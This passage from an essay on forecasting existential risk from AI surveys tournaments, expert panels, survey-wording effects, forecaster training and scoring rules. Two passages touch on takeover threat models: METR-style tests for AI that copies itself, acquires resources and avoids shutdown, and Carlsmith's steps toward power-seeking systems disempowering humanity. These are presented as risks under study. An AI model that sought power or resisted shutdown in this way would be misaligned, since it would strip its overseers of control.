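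Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have kept disagreeing because people with limited time and attention look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong. Ideal reasoners who studied the same evidence for four months should have moved towards each other. If this explanation is right, people should hold their strongest views on distant questions, where forecasts can't be checked. The people most worried about AI did make extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the short-run questions,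 and that both underestimated AI progress.

This pattern fits confirmation-seeking, but it also fits an honest belief that AI will improve slowly at first and then very fast. Karger made a similar point in the interview when he said that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Two people who expect different curves can therefore make the same forecast for next year.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive accounts for only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption.

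Both experts and superforecasters still gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

To test whether the participants had misunderstood each other, the institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

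The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Collapse meant a population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which they tried to summarise each other's views.

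| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released AI model GPT-4. The sceptics' initial estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians.

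By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. The study's strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain much of it either. When asked the looser question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics still gave a median of 1%, compared with 32% for the other side. This suggests that the sceptics' low estimates did not depend only on expecting a few people to survive in remote places.

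The researchers had hoped the groups disagreed about something they could observe soon. Together with the participants, they came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Most would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

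According to Karger, the sceptics gave a "yes" about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A person's estimates after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance of each answer, have to average out to their current estimate. A "no", which the sceptics think is 99% likely, should therefore lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. The concerned group would become less worried after a "no", because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the expected gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5%.

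One reason the figure is so small is that each side expects events to fit its existing view. Even the answer that would surprise the sceptics most would leave their estimate at 1%, far below the other group's. In 2030 people will be able to see which side forecast these questions better, but that will be only weak evidence of which side was right about the risk to 2100.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing. They disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping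 the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about the world in general, which sceptics assumed usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. In the tournament, too, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which looks more like a general outlook than separate conclusions about each risk.

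Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about the multi-step arguments. One pointed out that whoever predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can say that nothing like it ever has. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter who has to make them, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign. This reply has some force, but less than it seems to, because the organisers chose these superforecasters partly because they were already sceptical after the tournament, and their records come from questions that mostly ran for less than two years.

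Scientists don't often persuade each other even when they can run an experiment together, and the 22 people arguing about AI had no experiment to run. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had tried an adversarial collaboration reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The newest figures

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about every six weeks. Its experts are more varied than those of 2022. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, alongside 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

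The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

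| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk would rise because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

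Even the 10% is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. Different people answered, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. A panel with 60 economists and few of the 2022 specialists might well have given a lower number in 2022 too.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. The share depends partly on what people count as caused by AI. Two people could expect the same engineered pandemic and the same number of deaths, but disagree about whether to attribute them to AI. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

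Superforecasters don't always give lower probabilities than experts. They gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters' doubts seem to be about the step from a serious accident to hundreds of millions of deaths.

To get one overall figure from the table, a reader would need the probability of each kind of progress. An earlier LEAP report gave 23% as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched events most closely. If every panellist were certain that progress would be middling, and equally certain that 23% of their colleagues would call it rapid, the average answer would be 23% even though nobody gave rapid progress any chance. The institute corrected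 the wording after criticism, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* records, and titotal published a breakdown of the error.

### How wording and selection move the answer

Much larger samples of AI researchers exist, but their answers also shift with the question. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers and randomly assigned them different versions of the extinction question. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted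 themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The average also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. For the version of the question with a median answer of 5%, the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist can truthfully report either figure as the average AI researcher's view.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the same version for the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend such an event are not typical. They also added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers are conditional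 probabilities.

The jump in the median makes the change in the audience's views look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, the middle ones 20 points wide, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same range. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject moved up and none moved down, while two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up. The lowest range was "under 5%", so a person who put the probability at one in a million had to give the same answer as a person who put it at 4%.

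Definitions can affect estimates more than any of this. In a Delphi study (a survey in which experts revise their answers over several rounds), experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030, according to *New paper: Prioritizing Risks from AI*. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. But the Delphi study counted $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, while LEAP required more than 800 million deaths.

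The wording of a question affects people's answers most when they know very little. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star, three others might have one, and the remaining two do not. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say one in six, counting only the star you know about. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. Both answers are reasonable, and they differ because you don't know whether the three uncertain sides have stars.

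### Why very small chances are so hard to state

The most troubling result came from a side experiment with the public. The institute recruited several hundred people online, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between those of the experts and the superforecasters. The researchers then gave the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked them to answer again, this time as odds. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million.

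The lower answers aren't necessarily better. Experts and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes alone at about one in 23,000, the least disputed estimate in the tournament. By that estimate, one in 15 million for all causes is roughly 650 times too low. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, neither 5% nor one in 15 million measured a belief people already held.

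Percentages encourage inflated answers because people mostly see them in elections and weather forecasts, where they range from about 5% to 95%. Someone who thinks an event almost certainly won't happen may write 1%, the smallest whole number above zero, while someone else with the same opinion writes 0. By contrast, people are familiar with odds of one in a million from lotteries. Karger suggested in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that people often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000.

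Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a similar split in *Prospect Theory* (1979), long before surveys about AI. They argued that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities, and so either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. Which error people make depends partly on how they learn about the event. People who learn from experience will often never see it. For example, a mishap with a 1% chance on each trip has a 61% chance of not occurring in 50 trips, and after 50 safe trips it is natural to treat the danger as zero. Reading a description makes people think about the event, and a vivid description makes it easy to imagine and hard to dismiss. People who answer a survey about human extinction have never experienced it but have just read a description of it, so they could make either error.

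Because answers can't go below zero, careless answers can also raise the mean of a small probability far more than they can lower it. If 95 out of 100 people answer 0.01% and the other five misread the question or answer carelessly and say 20%, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times what nearly everyone said. The median is resistant to this kind of error, but not to half the sample rounding up to 1%.

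Experts and superforecasters may be less suggestible than the public. An employee of the institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, argued that most of the experts already had considered opinions and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader answered that the effect could be a thousand times weaker for them and still change their estimates a great deal. The public's answers fell by a factor of 750,000, so the weaker effect would still cut a 3% estimate by a factor of 750, to 0.004%.

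Researchers can at least test ways of asking for probabilities by using rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. His team had not yet repeated the odds experiment with experts or superforecasters.

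## Can skill at forecasting such risks be measured or trained?

If many people can't tell a 2% chance from one in 300,000, perhaps training could help. The best evidence on training comes from forecasting tournaments run between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, which allowed it to run experiments on how people learn to forecast.

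### An hour of training

The project assigned volunteers at random to a short course or to no course. The course took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar things had happened before, to average several estimates, to use statistical models where they existed, and to watch for common errors such as overconfidence. The volunteers then forecast for about nine months, choosing from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reported these average Brier scores:

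| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

They used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, it gives double the score of the version described earlier, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The course was randomly assigned, so it probably caused the improvement. But the analysis left out everyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, which could distort the comparison if training affected who kept forecasting.

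It is less clear which part of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked the principles they had used for each forecast, and the forecasts based on similar past cases (a reference class) had the best scores. But people chose what to tick, and they may have looked for past cases mainly on the easier questions. In the same data, post-mortems of old forecasts went with worse scores, presumably because people hold post-mortems after doing badly. Still, starting with a reference class is the best-supported advice in the course, and there is no agreed reference class for human extinction caused by AI.

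*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined overconfidence in the first three years of the same project, using almost half a million forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. Some forecasters worked alone and others in online teams of about 15. The researchers compared the probability each forecaster gave to the answer they thought most likely with how often such answers were right.

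| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the benefit lasted all year. Even the untrained volunteers did well compared with the political experts in Tetlock's older study, who were overconfident by 12 points on average and by more than 20 points when they made long-term forecasts in their own fields.

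The remaining errors were largest at the extremes. Forecasters claimed to be certain in about 8% of forecasts, but were right in only 84% of those. On yes-or-no questions, this means that outcomes they had called impossible regularly happened. Many of the worst cases came soon after a question opened, when people may have been gambling on an exceptionally good score. But most estimates of extinction risk are also close to zero, where this unusually well-calibrated group did worst.

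### Why those questions suited learners

People who forecast human extinction by 2100 don't get the kind of feedback that IARPA's volunteers got. IARPA's questions had clear answers and stayed open for 114 days on average. The average volunteer forecast on 65 of them, could revise a forecast at any time, and saw an updated score whenever another question closed. Someone who felt 90% sure but was right only 70% of the time would find out within months. Moore and colleagues compare these conditions with those of weather forecasters, who are known for their good calibration and learn the next day whether it rained.

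They suspect that the feedback mattered, but they couldn't test this because every volunteer received it. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. Chang and colleagues likewise found that taking part in an earlier year did not by itself improve accuracy. People who made more forecasts per question did score better. This could be because practice helps, because keen people are better forecasters, or because people who revise a forecast have read more recent news.

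IARPA also left out questions about events it thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because it considered them too easy. This was sensible for a competition, but it means the project hardly tested forecasters on rare events. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on all 344 questions and still be unable to tell whether a particular disaster has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of happening.

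### Does a good record favour anyone's view of extinction?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people short-run questions and questions about extinction, so researchers could look for a link between the two. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields scored almost the same. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

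The two groups reached their similar scores in different ways. The AI figures below are the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred. The climate technology figures are median forecasts for 2024.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| AI's score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% | happened |
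| AI's score on the MMLU knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% | happened |
| AI's score on the QuALITY reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate technology. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gives weight to the tournament's extinction estimates should prefer those from superforecasters, because domain experts had done worse in past research. The 2025 results remove much of the reason for that preference, at least for AI.

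Most individuals were also less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute then divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Alexander's defence of one-off probabilities relied on forecasters' track records, but in this tournament a reader who trusted only the people with the best records would have had no reason to move towards either the worried or the unworried.

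Short-run skill may still be useful for judging extinction risk, despite the absence of a correlation. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, especially when several of them depended on the same surprise about language models, and this makes a real correlation harder to detect. More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

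### Forecasting AI since 2025

Forecasts of AI progress continued to be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on par with the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

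Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that the sceptics were wrong, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he includes his own misses. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He also expected it to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He thinks his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic, though he still counts it as within his range of uncertainty.

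Todd's comparison contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who bet on the new trend would now seem very good at forecasting AI results on tests of mathematics, programming and much else, because one correct guess would have improved all of those forecasts.

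Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

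For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones even though they reject forecasts of extinction. Milestones occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record, and skill at predicting some is evidence of skill at predicting others. Such a record is useful for judging forecasts of how soon AI could become dangerous, but much less useful for judging forecasts of whether it would then kill everyone. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so those who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its effects on the world.

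### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Long-range forecasts with known outcomes are scarce because someone has to collect the forecasts and then wait years to check them. Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his study of political experts, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They had deliberately chosen topics that change slowly. One set of questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and another asked which borders would move or which regions would break away.

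Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just predicting proliferation more often. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that used the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on their own subject, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others.

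So expertise can help over 25 years, at least on some subjects, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The organisers also had forecasters answer in steps of 10% and told them to round down to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Zero made up 65% of all answers, and we can't tell from them whether anyone could distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one.

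In 1997 the forecasters also gave probabilities for the use of at least one nuclear weapon in combat. The averages were:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No country used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but this is very weak evidence that they understood the risk better. They gave 25 years without nuclear use an 89% chance and the others gave it 82%, so the specialists' probability for what happened was less than 1.1 times the others'. Someone might still trust the specialists more because of their record on proliferation, but doing so would hardly change the estimate for 2097, because the two groups nearly agree on it.

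The agreement may itself come from an error. If the yearly risk is *f*, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, and people tend to underestimate how quickly this chance grows with *T*. If the yearly risk is constant, an 11% chance over 25 years becomes 37% over a century, close to the specialists' 40%. An 18% chance becomes 55%, but the other forecasters said 42%. They may have believed the danger would fade, and averaging people who disagree also lowers the century figure somewhat. But Tetlock and colleagues found the same pattern in the proliferation and border forecasts, where most people who began at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little.

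They also calculated how the scores would have changed if someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007. The specialists would have done worse than everybody else, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 and a logarithmic score of 3.21 against 2.63. They point out that this is inevitable when experts give a disaster a lower probability than other people do and it then happens. They recommend the logarithmic score for cataclysms because it penalizes forecasters much more for giving a very low probability to something that then happens.

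### Can anyone catch a forecaster who exaggerates?

Punishing people who dismiss real dangers does not stop others from exaggerating small ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such exaggeration is undetectable in practice. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the perfect one to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

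If ε is the 1% floor and *p* is the true probability, the two forecasters differ only when *p* is below ε, which is true of one question in a hundred. On such a question, the floor worsens the cautious forecaster's Brier score by an average of (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, the difference is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Under the logarithmic score it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

The perfect forecaster's tiny advantage is hard to detect because scores vary so much by chance. For a single forecast, the standard deviation, σ, is about 0.2 for the Brier score and 0.5 for the logarithmic score. If each person answers *N* separate questions, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*N*). To have the better average 95% of the time, the perfect forecaster needs an average advantage, *d*, of 1.645 times that. Solving for *N* gives 2 × (1.645σ/*d*)², which is about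 two billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor kept only the powers of ε, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, so on their own assumptions their figure for the logarithmic score is about twenty times too low.

But their forecasters answer different questions, so one can win by drawing easier ones. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions and state the same probability on 99 out of 100. They get the same score on those 99, so luck there cancels out. Only the questions where they disagree add variation to the comparison, so far fewer questions are needed to tell which forecaster is better. The number falls by another factor of a hundred if researchers ask only about events with a true chance below 1%.

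| Set-up | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, any probability | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all rare events | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures are rough because they are based on a bell curve for average scores, which is inexact when only a handful of the events occur. A thousand questions about rare events would be a big project, but a research institute could manage it.

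Gross exaggeration would show up sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 comparable, independent events, and none of them happens. If the true chance were 1% each time, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so it counts strongly against the 1% estimate, even without a second forecaster for comparison. The same test works for smaller probabilities but needs proportionally more events. Testing an estimate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 comparable events, which is infeasible for almost anything a person would forecast one case at a time.

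Comparable cases are hard to find. Three hundred years without an AI takeover would not count, because AI posed no danger in 1800. One could instead use the forecaster's own record, and collect 300 possible coups, epidemics and market crashes to which the same person gave a 1% chance. If none occurred, that person exaggerates the risk of such events. Concluding that they also exaggerate the risk from AI requires assuming that they judge AI in the same way, which is a choice of reference class. A person could be excellent at forecasting coups but far too worried about AI because all their friends are, or far too calm about it because nothing like it has happened before. Formal methods that weight experts by their answers to test questions have to make the same assumption.

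Narayanan and Kapoor make this point separately with the example of a forecaster who is very good at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is not a good reason to believe the announcement. This argument is stronger than the one about a trillion forecasts. Researchers could measure people's skill at judging rare events in general, and with enough effort could probably teach it, but they would still have to argue that the skill extends to AI.

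Skill is also hard to measure when questions aren't independent. The answers to 300 questions about AI disasters in the same year could all depend on whether one company's safeguards held. The questions would then be closer to one test of a forecaster's skill than to 300.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push forecasters towards exaggeration. They argue that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end, because the logarithmic score penalises a wrong 0% so heavily. But the best score comes from reporting the mean, as they concede in a footnote. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. The mean is about 0.34%, much closer to the top of the range than the middle value of 0.01% is. This looks like exaggeration to someone who expected the middle value. But if the forecaster's uncertainty was well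 judged, about 0.34% of the events would happen over many such questions, so 0.34% is the calibrated answer.

### Scoring people against each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for dates after 2030, is meant to avoid the wait for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting a skilled group's answers. Suppose a panel has to estimate how many deaths a new road law will prevent over 30 years. Each member knows that the others will study accident records, so the best way to predict their answers is to study the same records and make an honest estimate.

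According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the method's developers tested it in several real settings, including forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies, and found that it produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. The defence of the method assumes that working harder brings a forecaster closer to the truth and that there is no easier way to guess what the others will say. Both assumptions were plausible for COVID-19 policies, since forecasters had infection data and earlier outbreaks to study.

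For AI extinction, both are doubtful. Forecasters could find little new evidence by working harder, and the medians published in 2022 now give everyone an easy guess. Suppose a new tournament rewards participants for predicting other superforecasters' answers. A participant who believes the risk is 5%, but expects the others to stay near the old median of 0.38%, will earn more by writing 0.4%. If most participants reason this way, the new median will be close to the old one and will appear to confirm it.

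A bias that everyone shares is even harder to notice, because the method rewards people for having it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a bias to push estimates of AI risk upwards, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with election forecasters who all favoured incumbents, whose mistake would become obvious after a few elections. They mention that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those less persuasive and set them aside because high estimates are the ones used to justify restrictions.

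So far, though, the shared error that researchers have been able to measure on AI is underestimating its progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster who foresaw this progress would have lost money by forecasting it. This error doesn't show that the extinction estimates are too low, because people can underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate the harm it will do. One partial remedy is to reward people for predicting the forecasts of a group whose habits and friends differ from their own. Agreement between such groups would be stronger evidence than agreement within one, but the experts and superforecasters of 2022 remained a factor of eight apart on extinction from AI.

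## Does breaking a catastrophe into steps give a better estimate?

Someone who has no idea how likely human extinction is may still have opinions about the steps that would lead to it. They can estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates, a method known as decomposition. If the steps are easier to judge than the whole, the result should be better than a direct guess. People who disagree widely about the risk of extinction, as the experts and superforecasters did in 2022, might also find out which step they disagree about.

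The rule for combining steps is a theorem called the chain rule. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given A, meaning the chance of B if A happens. Suppose a town has a 30% chance of a dry summer. In a dry summer, the chance of a forest fire nearby is 50%, and such a fire has a 20% chance of reaching the houses. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. Someone who instead used the chance of a fire in an average summer, say 20%, would get 1.2%, which is too low because the second step should assume a dry summer.

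### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the chain rule to estimate the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

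| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
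| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave reasons for each number. Developers can't directly control the objectives of a system they train by rewarding good results, but they have decades to learn how, and ordinary testing should expose many problems. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and a disaster of that size might lead governments to ban the systems responsible. But by then people would already have ignored many smaller warnings.

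Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes to the steps are enough to do that. Adding ten points to every step, up to the maximum of 100%, gives 75%, 90%, 50%, 75%, 50% and 100%, for a total of 12.7%, about two and a half times the original 5%. Subtracting ten points from every step gives a total of 1.6%. Yet few people could explain why a step such as "humanity permanently loses power" deserves 40% and not 50%.

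### Finding the disagreement

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published superforecasters' estimates for the same six steps. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared their medians with his original figures:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
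| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

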